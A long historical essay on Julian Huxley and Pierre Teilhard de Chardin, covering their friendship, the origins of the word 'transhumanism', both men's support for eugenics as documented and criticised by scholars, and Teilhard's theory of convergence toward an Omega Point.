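# Julian Huxley, Teilhard de Chardin and the birth of transhumanism

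## Julian Huxley, Teilhard de Chardin and their friendship

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a British evolutionary biologist, a prolific writer of popular science and the first Director General of UNESCO. In 1951 he gave the name "transhumanism" to his long-held belief that humanity could and should direct its own further evolution. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who wrote a Christian philosophy of evolution that his superiors never allowed him to publish. The two met in Paris in 1946 and stayed friends until Teilhard's death. Because Huxley began using the word "transhumanism" only after they met, some scholars have credited Teilhard with much of the idea.

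The word "transhumanism" now mostly refers to a later movement, which formed around the time Huxley died. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, defines present-day transhumanism as a philosophy and social movement whose followers think we can and should use science and technology to fundamentally improve the human condition. Their projects range from gene editing and implanted devices to the search for a way to end death.

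### The two men in 1946

Huxley came from a famous scientific family. His grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, had been Charles Darwin's best-known defender. By the 1930s Julian was a public figure himself, and Dunér recounts that readers of the weekly *Spectator* ranked him above the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Ernest Rutherford in a list of Britain's five best brains. His main scientific book was *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942). Darwin had explained evolution chiefly by natural selection, in which individuals whose inherited traits suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so that those traits spread over many generations. But he lacked a sound theory of inheritance. Huxley's book joined the study of whole organisms to population genetics, the mathematics of how genes become more or less common in a population, and biologists still call the combined theory the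 modern synthesis. Huxley did not believe in God, though he had long thought that humanity needed something to fill the role of a religion.

Teilhard grew up in Auvergne, in central France, the fourth of eleven children, and joined the Jesuits in 1899. According to Cowell's *Chronology*, he taught school in Cairo, studied theology at Hastings, was ordained a priest in 1911 and served as a stretcher-bearer on the Western Front. By 1922, when he took a doctorate on fossil mammals, he was teaching geology at the Catholic Institute of Paris.

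His trouble with Rome began in the same year. A fellow Jesuit asked him for a private paper on original sin, the doctrine that the first human couple disobeyed God and that all their descendants share in the fault. Teilhard treated the Fall as something spread over the whole of cosmic time, and he dropped the earthly paradise. The paper reached Rome, though he did not know how. Prats (2019) explains in *Le Phénomène humain de Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, un mémoire scientifique?* that Teilhard's superiors feared a reaction from the Holy Office, the Vatican body that policed doctrine and books. They took away his teaching post and sent him back to China, where he had already done fieldwork. He spent most of the next twenty years there and helped to date Peking Man, the early human whose skullcap a Chinese colleague dug up in 1929. Huxley later enjoyed the irony that Teilhard's superiors, by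 removing him from Paris for his ideas on human evolution, had brought him to one of the most important discoveries on that subject.

The Jesuit authorities also turned down Teilhard's devotional book *Le Milieu divin* in 1927. In August 1944 he learned that Rome had refused his major work, *Le Phénomène humain* (*The Phenomenon of Man*), written between 1938 and 1940. In 1947 his regional Jesuit superior restricted him to strictly scientific publications, and a year later the order would not let him take a chair at the Collège de France. In 1950 Rome rejected a shorter, reworked version of *Le Phénomène humain*.

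He still had readers. Friends copied his essays and passed them around, and from 1939 Jeanne Mortier, an admirer who became his secretary, organised the duplication of typescripts in quantity. Prats points out that texts circulated this way had no official existence and so could not be put on the Index, the Church's list of forbidden books. The Church never stopped him from publishing his work on fossils, so the line between science and philosophy mattered a great deal to him in practice. Around 1947, before another attempt to get Rome's approval for *Le Phénomène humain*, he added a foreword asking people to read it purely as a scientific treatise.

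Many biologists would not have agreed to read it that way, because Teilhard thought that evolution was heading somewhere. Explaining a process by its goal is called teleology, and natural selection seemed to have made it unnecessary in biology. Huxley's position was different but awkward, because he saw a direction in the history of life yet held that selection worked blindly and that evolution had no real purpose until human beings arrived with purposes of their own.

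### Letters, meetings and plans

On 12 July 1941 Teilhard wrote to his friend Henri Breuil, a priest and prehistorian, about Huxley's essay collection *The Uniqueness of Man*. He said its thinking came very near to the ideas he was struggling to put into words, except that God was missing. In 1944, after reading Huxley's *What Dare I Think?*, he contacted Huxley for the first time. Dunér's source for this is the biography of Teilhard by Claude Cuénot, who knew him personally.

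The war kept Teilhard in Peking until March 1946. He reached Paris in May and met Huxley there that year (in the winter, according to Dunér), while Huxley was working on the new UNESCO. Huxley described the meeting in his introduction to Teilhard de Chardin's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), which came out in English in 1959. He wrote that he had discovered they "were on the same quest" and had followed parallel roads since their twenties. He was recommending a dead friend's book, and some of the harmony he described may be hindsight, but their letters also suggest it. The two men told each other how glad they were to have found someone who agreed with them on so many things. Dunér cites a letter Huxley sent on 16 November 1949, long before he wrote the introduction.

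They also talked of setting up a group to study humanity's future and further evolution, though Dunér calls these plans loose. The most definite known version came from Teilhard, who, according to Cowell, suggested to Huxley on 22 March 1951 "a research institute for studying and controlling the forces of self-(ultra-) evolution". The word "controlling" shows that a Jesuit was proposing to an atheist that science should help to steer human evolution as well as describe it.

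The programme was to include eugenics, a term the English scientist Francis Galton coined in 1883 for the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. In a footnote to his introduction, Huxley mentioned that Teilhard had envisaged a section for eugenics in an "Institute for Human Studies", very possibly the same project as in the 1951 letter. Huxley was a committed eugenicist and later presided over the British Eugenics Society. *The Extent and Impact of Racism and Eugenics in the Writings of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin SJ* documents Teilhard's firm commitment to eugenics in the last fifteen years of his life, a period that includes his whole friendship with Huxley. It also documents how little Teilhard scholars have discussed this commitment. Though the two men disagreed about other things, both believed that humanity had a right to intervene in its own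 heredity.

At the end of 1951 Teilhard settled in New York as a research associate of the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research. He and Huxley met again in October 1954, six months before Teilhard's death, at "Unity of Knowledge", a conference for the bicentenary of Columbia University. The physicist Niels Bohr, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky also took part. Huxley worked in the same discussion group as Teilhard and remembered it as a privilege.

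### Disagreements

Huxley left God out of his books in 1941 and continued to do so. In the 1951 essay that introduced the word transhumanism to the public, he called God an "erroneous hypothesis", and meant this to apply to humanity's spiritual life as much as to the physical world. The matter must have been important to Teilhard, who once told his friend and fellow Jesuit Pierre Leroy, in a conversation Cowell quotes, that a God who was not personal would not be a God.

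In the spring of 1952, Huxley was editing an anthology and refused an article Teilhard had submitted because it was not scientific enough. That February, Teilhard had completed "The Transformation and Prolongation in Man of the Process of Evolution", a text written specially for Huxley. It is plausible that this was the refused article, since the dates fit and the text was meant for Huxley, but nobody has shown that it was. Dunér reports both facts without connecting them, taking the refusal from Teilhard's letters to Leroy and the February text from Cuénot's biography.

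Whichever text it was, the reason for the refusal was a sensitive one for Teilhard. In November 1951 he had told Mortier that one of his plans for New York was to organise research on "convergence", his term for the drawing together of human groups and minds into one connected whole. He wanted this research to be scientific enough for him to consider himself in line with Rome, so he needed his central idea to count as science. Huxley, who was among the most sympathetic biologists he could have hoped for, had now judged one of his papers not scientific enough.

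Teilhard also had complaints about Huxley, which he made to Leroy rather than to Huxley himself. He described Huxley as having a "rather boyish human faith". In January 1953 he wrote that Huxley and other biologists failed to "rise from their initial plane". Dunér suggests he meant that they lacked the gift for metaphysics and the understanding of faith needed to predict the future. Teilhard found Huxley's ideas diffuse because no theology held them together. He was somewhat condescending, but he also had a real argument. If humanity is to direct its own evolution, someone has to say toward what goal, and Teilhard doubted that confidence in human beings alone could supply one.

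The remarks do not seem to mark any cooling between them. Dunér cites the same two pages of Leroy's edition of the letters for both the planned working group and the "boyish" comment, so Teilhard was apparently making plans with Huxley and patronising him at about the same time. The edition also contains the warmest line he is known to have written about their friendship, "I think we like each other very much." Dunér applies it to the late 1940s, but it appears after the news of the rejected article and before the letter of January 1953. This suggests a later date if the letters are in chronological order, in which case the affection survived the rejection.

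### The committee of 1955

Teilhard died in New York on Easter Sunday, 10 April 1955. He had left his manuscripts to Mortier in a will of July 1951. As Huxley explained to English readers, the Church's rule on permission applied only to living writers, so she was free to publish them. She still asked for the imprimatur, the Church's licence to print, but the archbishop of Paris refused it. In its place she used a list of eminent scientists at the front of *Le Phénomène humain*. She told the publisher in July 1955 that, with names like these, a censure by the Holy Office would amount to a condemnation of science. The book appeared that autumn. Rome warned bishops to keep it out of seminaries but did not put it on the Index of Forbidden Books.

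Huxley belonged to a committee which, Dunér writes, "was set up to arrange publication of" Teilhard's writings. This probably overstates his role. Prats found in the archives that six people did the publishing: Mortier, Leroy, Cuénot, the palaeontologist Jean Piveteau, the science editor André George and another Jesuit, François Russo. The scientists on the longer, honorary list only lent their names, and Cuénot assured those he approached that signing was a tribute to Teilhard and did not commit them to his theses. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson signed, although he thought Teilhard's views ignored the evidence. The historian Arnold Toynbee also signed, and *Time* magazine later named him and Huxley as members of the international committee that had sponsored the books. Huxley was most likely on the honorary list too. Since that list included people who disagreed with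 Teilhard altogether, his membership is weak evidence of what he believed.

Huxley also wrote introductions to *The Phenomenon of Man* and to the English edition of Teilhard's *Letters from a Traveller*, which Kelly, an Australian physician, reviewed for a Catholic medical journal. In the second volume of his memoirs (1973), Huxley recalled that some of his friends had "bitterly attacked" him for supporting Teilhard's work. *Teilhard the Jesuit and Huxley the agnostic* (2019), a notice of Rasoul Sorkhabi's study of the two men, reports that Huxley called Teilhard a wonderful man and said he was "grateful to have been his colleague and his friend".

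## Huxley's evolutionary humanism and the naming of transhumanism

Huxley had been working on a theory of progress for almost thirty years when he met Teilhard in 1946. That theory already contained most of what he later called transhumanism, including the weakest steps in the argument.

### Progress as control

Huxley began his career when biologists worried that species could degenerate as easily as advance. The zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester had argued in 1880 that animals that get food and safety too easily tend to degenerate, and that humanity might be degenerating too. In private notes of December 1917, which Dunér quotes, Huxley admitted that many biological writers denied progress altogether and that much evolutionary change was not progress. He wanted a definition that allowed for both points, and decided that an organism progresses when it gains more control over its environment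 and more independence of it, as warm-blooded animals had. The idea goes back to his first book, published in 1912, where he explained what makes an organism an individual by borrowing the boast of Nietzsche's Zarathustra that accidents could no longer happen to him.

He also plotted progress against time. On his graph, a line marked ABC climbs gently as far as B and then shoots upwards. Up to B, general progress follows the curve for bodily progress, because an animal's build does more for its survival than its mind does. After B, mind matters more, and the line follows the curve for mental progress. B is a critical point after which evolution works in a new way, and it falls roughly where human beings appear. Huxley expected his fellow experimentalists to find the graph unscientific. There is no obvious unit for measuring control in both a jellyfish and an ape, so the steepness of the line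 after B reflects his judgement more than data.

In the 1920s he turned this into a history of the universe in three phases. Inorganic matter gave rise to life, and life gave rise to the human mind. The process was continuous, but it acquired a new method at each critical point. In the human phase, which he first called "psychozoic" and later "psychosocial", people pass on traits through genes and experience through speech, writing and print. Huxley remarked that the naturalist Lamarck seemed to have been right after all about this phase, since human beings can inherit what their parents acquired. Each generation starts from what the last one learned, so change speeds up.

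In the 1930s Huxley came to believe that natural selection had nearly stopped producing major advances, which made humanity indispensable to further progress. He distinguished specialisation, which fits an animal to one way of life and leaves it vulnerable if conditions change, from all-round improvement. He thought most lines of descent had specialised until they reached limits of size or metabolism, and that human dominance held back the rest. In 1950 he could name only one large-scale advance in about ten million years, the evolution of man. He had written in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* that progress "hangs on but a single thread", by which he meant human germ-plasm, the material of heredity.

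The South African palaeontologist Robert Broom was an awkward supporter of this idea. He believed that a higher power had planned evolution with humans as its final goal. Huxley wrote to him admiringly in 1933, then left Broom's name out of the 1934 edition of *The Science of Life*, the popular biology book Huxley had written with H. G. Wells. Broom was a respected scientist, but few of his colleagues accepted his claim that evolution had ended. The historian Marc Swetlitz, whom Dunér follows here, attributes the omission to this.

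Huxley accepted Broom's conclusion but rejected the idea of a planner. He saw evolution moving toward higher organisation, control and independence, but called its appearance of design a "pseudo-teleology". He enjoyed the "glorious paradox" that a blind mechanism had produced an animal with purposes. On this view, if human beings want evolution to have a goal, they have to choose it themselves.

### Two weak steps

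Huxley's measure of progress, control over the environment, seems to favor humans. The biologist Francisco Ayala later objected that all organisms interact with their environment but do not control it, though Dunér suggests beavers and their dams as a possible counterexample. If Ayala is right, Huxley had chosen a human ability as his measure, and humans would naturally rank highest. Dobzhansky, who also believed in evolutionary progress, measured it by adaptability instead. Huxley replied that he had deduced the ranking from biological facts, such as mammals replacing reptiles as the dominant group. He readily granted that such advances were very rare.

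The reply works better for the past than for the future. Warm blood did free animals from the weather, and humans played no part in that. But to show that only humans can go further, Huxley had to treat the specialisations of every other animal as dead ends and the human brain as an all-round improvement. Dunér notes that Huxley apparently did not count the growth of brain power as a specialisation. Without that exemption, his argument that everything now depends on us is much weaker.

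The other weak step is from what evolution has done to what people ought to do. Huxley's grandfather, T. H. Huxley, had refused to take it. In his Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893), he described nature as harsh and chaotic, and said that treating others as you would like them to treat you meant refusing to continue the struggle for existence. He concluded that civilisation had to fight nature, including human nature. Fifty years later, in a lecture in the same series, Julian argued that evolution could supply general ethical standards. He thought they differed because scientific progress had since led to a better understanding of what morality was.

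Huxley also answered that people and their morals are products of evolution, so even acting "against nature" is part of the process. He wanted human choice to replace natural selection, not imitate it, and Dunér sees his view on this point as close to his grandfather's. But a natural origin for morality does not make control and independence good. Degeneration and extinction are natural too, so anyone who looks to evolution for guidance has to choose which part of it to follow. Huxley was more convincing when he wrote that humans must formulate their purposes themselves. On that view, evolution determines what people have to work with but not what they should want.

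### The essay of 1957

Huxley's *Transhumanism*, the five-page essay that opens his *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), is the best-known statement of his outlook. It begins with the claim that the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. Huxley then compares man to someone suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Nobody asked man whether he wanted the post, and he cannot turn it down, because whatever he does will affect the future of life on earth. This last point is plausible even to someone who rejects Huxley's theory of progress, since a species can have enormous effects on others without being the high point of evolution.

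Huxley described humanity's job as "the fullest realization of man's possibilities", by individuals, communities and the species. He thought that even the most fortunate people lived far below their capacity, and that the exploration of human nature had scarcely begun. He proposed mostly gentle means, including better education and self-education, and more beautiful surroundings, since he considered ugly or depressing towns "immoral". He thought people could learn techniques for mystical ecstasy or spiritual peace, as they do for dancing and tennis. He also called for a concerted policy to limit population growth, arguing that the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity". In the book's preface, he warned more bluntly that without such limits man would become a "cancer of the planet".

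The essay does not discuss machines or genetics. Huxley defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through new possibilities "of and for his human nature". Possibilities *of* human nature are presumably those that people already have in them, while possibilities *for* it could include changes to that nature. A few lines later, Huxley promises an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking Man, who belonged to another species, *Homo erectus*. The comparison may only be a figure of speech, but it seems to conflict with "man remaining man".

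### Eugenics

Dunér reports that Huxley had already described managing evolution on this planet as humanity's role in his 1936 Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society. In that lecture, *Eugenics and Society*, Huxley called Nordic supremacy a myth and said that "Aryan" can have no genetic meaning because it refers to speakers of a type of language. He also attacked the class prejudice of older eugenicists. He argued that the poor were shorter because of how they lived, and he wanted better food, exercise and schooling for everyone.

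Huxley had a eugenic reason for wanting equality. He thought that no one could tell which differences between people were inherited until everyone lived in similarly good conditions, and that the great eugenic movement could not begin until then. He argued that accepting society as it stood would mean planning for a capitalist class system and a nationalist one, and he preferred to improve the environment and the genes together. He expected many people to defend Nazi Germany's recent eugenic measures, "even if some of them be crude and unscientific". His objection was that overpopulation and war would be "dysgenic", meaning bad for the inherited quality of a population. He did not mention the people the German state was sterilising by force in that objection. In 1934 he had said that no responsible person would propose compulsory sterilisation, but in 1931 he and Wells had suggested that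 people they called unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept sterilisation.

Huxley kept the same goal after the war. In *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (1946), a pamphlet for the commission preparing the new organisation, he proposed evolutionary humanism as a philosophy for UNESCO, which declined to make the text official. *The "good" Eugenicist* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he complained of the "dead weight of genetic stupidity, physical weakness, mental instability, and disease-proneness" in the species. He conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically and psychologically impossible for many years, but wanted UNESCO to inform the public in the meantime so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". Yet in the same pamphlet he insisted on human dignity, equality and mutual respect, and denied that the state was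 a higher end than the individual.

Huxley gave a second Galton Lecture in 1962, while president of the Eugenics Society. According to Dunér, he spoke of a "shortage of brains" fit to run a complicated modern world and hoped to breed for co-operation as well as intelligence. In this period he recommended artificial insemination with frozen sperm from "outstanding male donors". He now stressed consent and persuasion, and wanted a variety of excellent people instead of one ideal type.

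By then many biologists had turned against such plans. In his 1959 Reith Lectures, Peter Medawar denied that anyone knew how to steer human evolution toward a chosen goal. Geneticists had also found far more variation in natural populations than they expected, and if that variation is useful, a breeding programme could do harm by reducing it. Huxley compared the resistance to eugenics with earlier prejudice against birth control. Prejudice may account for some of the public's distaste, but the comparison does not answer Medawar's objection that the knowledge did not exist. Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, had warned in a 1942 letter that a religion occupied with a better future risked becoming ruthless in pursuit of it.

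### What "transcend" meant

Scholars disagree about how much of this belongs to transhumanism. In Dunér's account, Deese understands the idea ecologically, as people recognising their unity with the universe and caring for the ecosystem they depend on. Zakariya understands it culturally, as humanity rising above the borders between nations, cultures and branches of knowledge, and so releasing a fixed store of potential it already has. Dunér accepts that Huxley sometimes meant these things, but argues that he also meant a physical change in the species.

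The essay by itself supports Zakariya's reading better than Deese's. Nearly everything Huxley proposes there would bring out "latent capacities", and he compares the work to mapping a country that already exists. The line in which man acts as an agent for the rest of the world and the warnings about population give Deese some support, but Huxley writes far more about human fulfilment than about other species.

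Dunér's case rests on Huxley's other writings, which support it strongly. In 1927 Huxley wrote that man's nature might change as much as the reptile's did when it became a mammal. In 1942 he saw no reason why selection should not push human abilities past their present upper limits, which is incompatible with a fixed store. Late in life he named "the eugenic transformation of man's genetic nature" as the final aim. He never used the word "posthuman", and the qualities he wanted to increase, such as intelligence, sympathy and creative power, were ones he already admired in people. Still, the essay alone does not show how much he was prepared to change human nature.

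### Dating the word

Huxley had trouble finding a name for his outlook. He used "scientific humanism" from the 1920s to the 1940s, but other people used it too, and it came to sound too materialistic to him. After the war he tried "evolutionary humanism". On 11 February 1951, he wrote a private note about T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, where he had found the word "transhuman". "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" he asked himself. The prefix suggested transformation, so it could replace "evolutionary" and refer to the future rather than the past. It also implied that average humanity was not enough, while "humanism" kept flesh-and-blood people as the foundation. He seems to have been quoting from memory, because he attributed the word to the play's doctor, but in the passage Dunér quotes, another character, Julia, says "transhumanised" to the doctor.

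Huxley first used the name "transhumanism" in public on 19 and 20 April 1951, in a two-part lecture in Washington called "Knowledge, Morality and Destiny", which the journal *Psychiatry* printed that year. *New Bottles for New Wine* brought the name to a wider audience in 1957. In that book he still alternated between "transhumanism" and "evolutionary humanism", and cross-referenced them in the index.

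Many writers nevertheless date the word to 1927, the year of Huxley's book *Religion Without Revelation*. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, trace the mistake to the book's revised edition of 1957, which does contain the word. They think it came in with a reprinted lecture of 1951, but Huxley says in the acknowledgements to *New Bottles for New Wine* that the lecture he worked into the revised edition was from 1953. Either date is about 25 years after the original book. Vita-More, in *Transhuman and Transhumanism*, a history from inside the later movement, makes the worse error of describing Huxley as a Catholic priest, presumably by confusing him with Teilhard.

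Huxley was not the first to use the word, and its root, "transhuman", is much older. Dante coined the Italian verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for his *Divine Comedy* in the early fourteenth century, and Henry Francis Cary used "transhuman" in his 1814 English translation. By the 1940s an American dictionary listed "transhuman" as a synonym for "superhuman". A reviewer in *The Times Literary Supplement* guessed in 1957 that Huxley had taken his term from Dante.

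The noun existed in French before the war. Jean Coutrot, an engineer who wanted to organise the economy and society on rational lines, used *transhumanisme* on 28 May 1939 in a talk at Pontigny, in Burgundy. Dunér gives the year as 1937, but the documents support 1939. Dard and Moatti's earliest evidence is a comment of 15 May 1939 on Coutrot's "transhumanist" schemes, so he may have had the word a little earlier. Dunér also says that Coutrot was not thinking of an evolution of human nature, but Dard and Moatti's account of the talk contradicts this. Coutrot used the word loosely, sometimes for an ideology that would unite different human types or different humanisms, but also for the idea that man has changed, is changeable and will therefore change again. Coutrot was a friend of Aldous Huxley, who could have passed the word from Coutrot to his brother Julian, or from Julian to Coutrot.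 Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to settle this.

In 1940 the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the word "transhumanism" for an idea he found in St Paul, that a human being has the power to rise above the human condition and meet God. The scholars Harrison and Wolyniak think Huxley had probably read Lighthall. Dunér replies that they offer no precise evidence, that Huxley had not met Lighthall, and that no letters between the two men exist.

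Teilhard used related words for more than a decade before Huxley's note. Dunér finds "trans-human" in Teilhard's 1937 essay *L'Énergie humaine* and again in 1942, when Teilhard asked whether thinking beings might one day combine into a "trans-human" synthesis. In 1949 Teilhard defined liberty as every man's chance to "trans-humanise" himself, once obstacles were removed and people had pooled the necessary means. He may have influenced Coutrot, whose circle held a public reading of *L'Énergie humaine* at Pentecost 1938. Coutrot said he was deeply struck by how closely it matched his own group's writings. The reading could have suggested Coutrot's noun to him if he adopted it in 1939, but not if he was already using it in 1937, the date Dunér gives.

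The best evidence for where Huxley got the word is still his private note of February 1951, in which he named Eliot while trying the word out. He could also have picked up "trans-human" from Teilhard, by then a friend, and forgotten the source. Teilhard's 1949 definition of liberty even resembles Huxley's 1957 essay, in which Huxley wanted to clear away the ideas and institutions that keep people from realising their possibilities. But Teilhard connected the trans-human with a final union of minds in Christ, whereas Huxley's transhumanism had no final state.

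## Teilhard's theory of convergence and Huxley's 1959 introduction

Huxley left humanity's future open, but Teilhard thought he could predict how it would end. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard reasoned from the chemistry of the early earth to the end of the world. Huxley recommended the book to English readers but rejected its conclusion. The biologist Peter Medawar thought Huxley should have rejected the whole book.

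### Complexity and consciousness

Teilhard de Chardin begins with the fact that people are conscious. At least one part of nature therefore has an inner side, which he calls its "within", as well as the outer side that scientists measure, its "without". He argues that physicists would have missed something important about matter in general if they had dismissed radium as abnormal, and that scientists make the same mistake when they set the human mind aside as an exception. He concludes that all matter has a within, however faint. By "consciousness" he means everything from the dimmest inner perception to human thought.

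Teilhard holds that the within grows richer as matter becomes more complex. Atoms join into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with nervous systems. He calls this the law of complexity and consciousness. He also supposes there are two kinds of energy. "Tangential" energy is roughly the energy physicists study, while "radial" energy is spiritual and draws things toward greater complexity and consciousness.

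The law is plausible for animals, since those with more elaborate brains seem to have richer mental lives. Teilhard supports it for atoms with little more than the comparison with radium. He admits that physicists could not ignore radium because they could measure its activity, and nobody can measure the inner life of an atom.

At one point in this ascent, our ancestors became aware of their own thinking, so that they not only knew things but knew that they knew them. Teilhard calls this reflection and compares it to water coming to the boil, when a little more heat produces a change of state. He considers it a critical point as important as the origin of life.

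Geologists already described the earth as nested layers of metal, rock, water and air, and Eduard Suess had added the biosphere, the layer of living things. Teilhard added the noosphere, a layer of thought that spread over the planet after reflection began. He wrote that a Martian able to detect mental as well as physical radiation would notice the earth's glow of thought before the blue of its seas or the green of its forests.

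### Thought on a round earth

The next step in Teilhard's argument depends on the earth being a sphere, with a limited surface. If the surface were unlimited, human groups could have kept moving apart, and he suspects that nothing like the modern world would have developed. Instead, they eventually ran out of empty land. From the Neolithic age onwards, people had to live closer together, and their minds stimulated each other. Railways, cars, aeroplanes and radio then extended each person's reach across the globe. Each such advance in effect makes the earth smaller, which increases the pressure and leads to further advances.

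Huxley illustrated convergence with an example from biology. Early *Homo sapiens* began to divide into distinct races, but migration and intermarriage mixed them again before they could become separate species. Humans are still one interbreeding species, while birds have split into about 8,500 species and insects into more than half a million. Later, cultures also grew apart and then began to mix as communications improved. Teilhard's image for this was a globe's meridians, which spread out from one pole and meet at the other.

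The comparison with birds is a little unfair, because birds are a whole class of animals with a long history, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. Teilhard called humanity almost newborn. But Huxley's explanation does not depend on this comparison. Animals that travel widely and interbreed are less likely to split into new species, and humans can also exchange ideas with people they will never meet.

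Teilhard thought crowding alone would not unite people. Writing around the outbreak of the Second World War, he saw that people under pressure often repelled each other like the grains of a powder. Attempts to organise them in millions had ended in Communism and National Socialism, which he called "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". But he suggested that totalitarianism was a distortion of something magnificent and therefore "quite near to the truth". He believed its builders had been right to want unity but had neglected the person.

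### The Omega Point

Teilhard's remedy was love, which he thought could join people without making them alike. He held that true union makes its members more distinct, as when cells specialise within a body or two lovers become more fully themselves. A final unity of minds would therefore strengthen each personality. It would also need a personal centre, which he called the Omega Point, because only a personal centre could attract love.

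Teilhard argued that Omega could not be merely a future product of human progress. It had to exist already to draw people together now, and it had to be outside time and space so that human achievements would survive the death of the planet. Without that assurance, he thought, humanity would eventually "go on strike" and refuse to work towards further evolution.

In the epilogue, Teilhard identifies Omega with Christ. He holds that God entered the world as a man, took charge of evolution from within, and is gathering all minds to himself, a process Teilhard calls "Christogenesis". At the end, he believes, humanity as a whole will pass a second critical point and leave its material base behind. This might happen in peace, or after a last split between those who accept Omega and those who refuse it. Teilhard says in his postscript that success is not certain, because chance and human freedom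 play a part. Earlier in the book, however, he says that man must reach the goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly".

This last part of the theory is much weaker than the part about the round earth. Even if people would stop working without the hope of a lasting result, that would only show what they need to believe. Teilhard also acknowledged that he would never have dared to propose the Omega Point if he had not already found it in his faith.

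### What Huxley accepted and what he changed

Huxley's introduction, dated December 1958, partly summarizes Teilhard and partly lists ideas that Huxley had reached independently. In *The Uniqueness of Man* he had already written that convergence outweighed divergence in human evolution, and had described humanity as a phenomenon for scientists to study. He praised Teilhard for insisting on both points and for treating everything in the universe as part of a process. He also shared Teilhard's belief in the importance of personality.

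Huxley particularly admired Teilhard's idea that life on earth was acquiring a head. Just as animals had evolved heads to hold their sense organs and brains, humanity's common pool of thought was beginning to serve as a head for evolution as a whole. Huxley's earlier, similar remark that evolution was becoming conscious of itself in modern scientific man had delighted Teilhard. Huxley concluded that people should organise the common pool of thought better so that they could understand and direct evolution. He named several conditions for further progress: a worldwide unity of thought with plenty of variety, love and co-operation, inner harmony, and more knowledge.

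Huxley also replaced much of Teilhard's vocabulary. He changed "hominisation", Teilhard's word for the process of becoming more fully human, to "progressive psychosocial evolution", and "complexification" to "convergent integration". He complained that "noosphere" could mean either thinking people and their relations or the body of ideas in which they live, and proposed "noosystem" for the second. These changes brought the theory closer to Huxley's own, because a biologist could use the new terms to discuss how people share and organise knowledge without believing in radial energy.

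Huxley also questioned Teilhard's claim that complexity causes mind, and thought it might have been better to call it a precondition. He wrote that a brain on its own was "biological nonsense", because a mind also needs sense organs, muscles and information about the world. Yet he accepted that something mind-like must exist throughout nature, and coined the word "mentoid" for it. On this point he was closer to Teilhard than one might expect of an atheist and experimental biologist.

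In a footnote, Huxley suggested treating Omega as a new kind of organisation beyond which we cannot yet see, instead of a final state. He added that extra-sensory perception might offer a clue to what lay further on. He found Teilhard unclear about whether the future union of minds was itself a god in the making, and thought Teilhard too readily personified things that are not persons. Like many scientists, Huxley could not follow him in reconciling the supernatural side of Christianity with evolution, but he insisted that this did not detract from the value of Teilhard's "naturalistic general approach".

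Huxley also worried that Teilhard sometimes wanted individual variety to merge into the new unity. Huxley seems to have misread him, because Teilhard repeatedly says that minds will come together in Omega without merging. But Huxley had reason to complain that Teilhard said little about the value of different cultures, beyond calling East and West complementary.

### Eugenics in Teilhard's texts

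Huxley conceded that biologists might find too little in the book about genetics and natural selection. He attached his footnote about Teilhard's planned eugenics section to this sentence, as if the plan partly made up for the omission.

Teilhard also called for eugenics in the book itself. He complained that "we have certainly allowed our race to develop at random", and asked what medical and moral measures should replace natural selection if people suppressed it. He wondered whether humanity was degenerating physically, and compared its many "misshapen subjects" with insect societies in which not one individual in a hundred thousand lacks an antenna. He did not want such uniformity in humans, but he thought they could learn from it. He wrote that people would have to develop "a nobly human form of eugenics" over the coming centuries.

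He extended the idea to society, where it meant planning the distribution of resources, migration into empty regions and the "physiology of nations and races". Elsewhere in the book he expected scientists to gain control of heredity through the discovery of genes, and to influence bodies and perhaps brains with hormones. He praised those who hoped humanity would one day seize "the tiller of the world".

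Teilhard rejected the idea that one race could advance by the death of others, calling it false and against nature. He said that humanity could reach the superhuman only if all people advanced together, though he allowed in a footnote that an elite might lead them. In *L'Énergie humaine* (1937) he had been harsher, asking how far developing the strong should take precedence over preserving the weak. He did not explain in either work who would decide which traits or people to favour.

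Still, eugenics is less central to Teilhard's theory than to Huxley's. Teilhard thought that human bodies had almost stopped evolving and that the individual brain might have reached its limit. He expected humanity to advance mainly by connecting minds, with better bodies as the material support.

### The scientific critics

*The Phenomenon of Man* was a success in Britain. Towers reports in *Teilhard de Chardin* that several critics chose it as their book of the year, and that one *Sunday Times* contributor thought it might be the book of the century. The theologian Paul Tillich, whom Stiernotte quotes, found Teilhard's description of evolution convincing but did not share his optimism.

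The philosopher Michael Polanyi was suspicious of this general approval. In a 1960 review, which Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) excerpts, he objected that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm. He took this as a sign that Teilhard had avoided the decisive questions. Huxley's introduction partly supports him, since Huxley was an atheist and could still endorse most of a book that ends with Christ.

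Medawar went much further in the journal *Mind* in 1961. He called most of the book nonsense, and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had taken such pains to deceive himself before deceiving others. He mainly objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy", "tension" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. Teilhard variously described consciousness as a form of energy, a dimension and a substance made of particles. He also said that complexity increased in geometrical progression, without having a scale to measure it.

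As Medawar read the book, Teilhard assumed that nothing wholly new could appear in evolution, so consciousness must have been present in matter from the start. Teilhard then took the growth of brains as the direction of evolution and projected it forward to a supreme consciousness. Medawar replied that there was no scientific evidence for a main line of evolution, and that Teilhard had to pass over plants and insects to find one. Medawar granted that evolution often produces more highly organised creatures. But he thought Teilhard's radial energy amounted to information in the engineers' sense, such as the genetic instructions in a fertilised egg, which can contain more of them than a bacterium without being more conscious.

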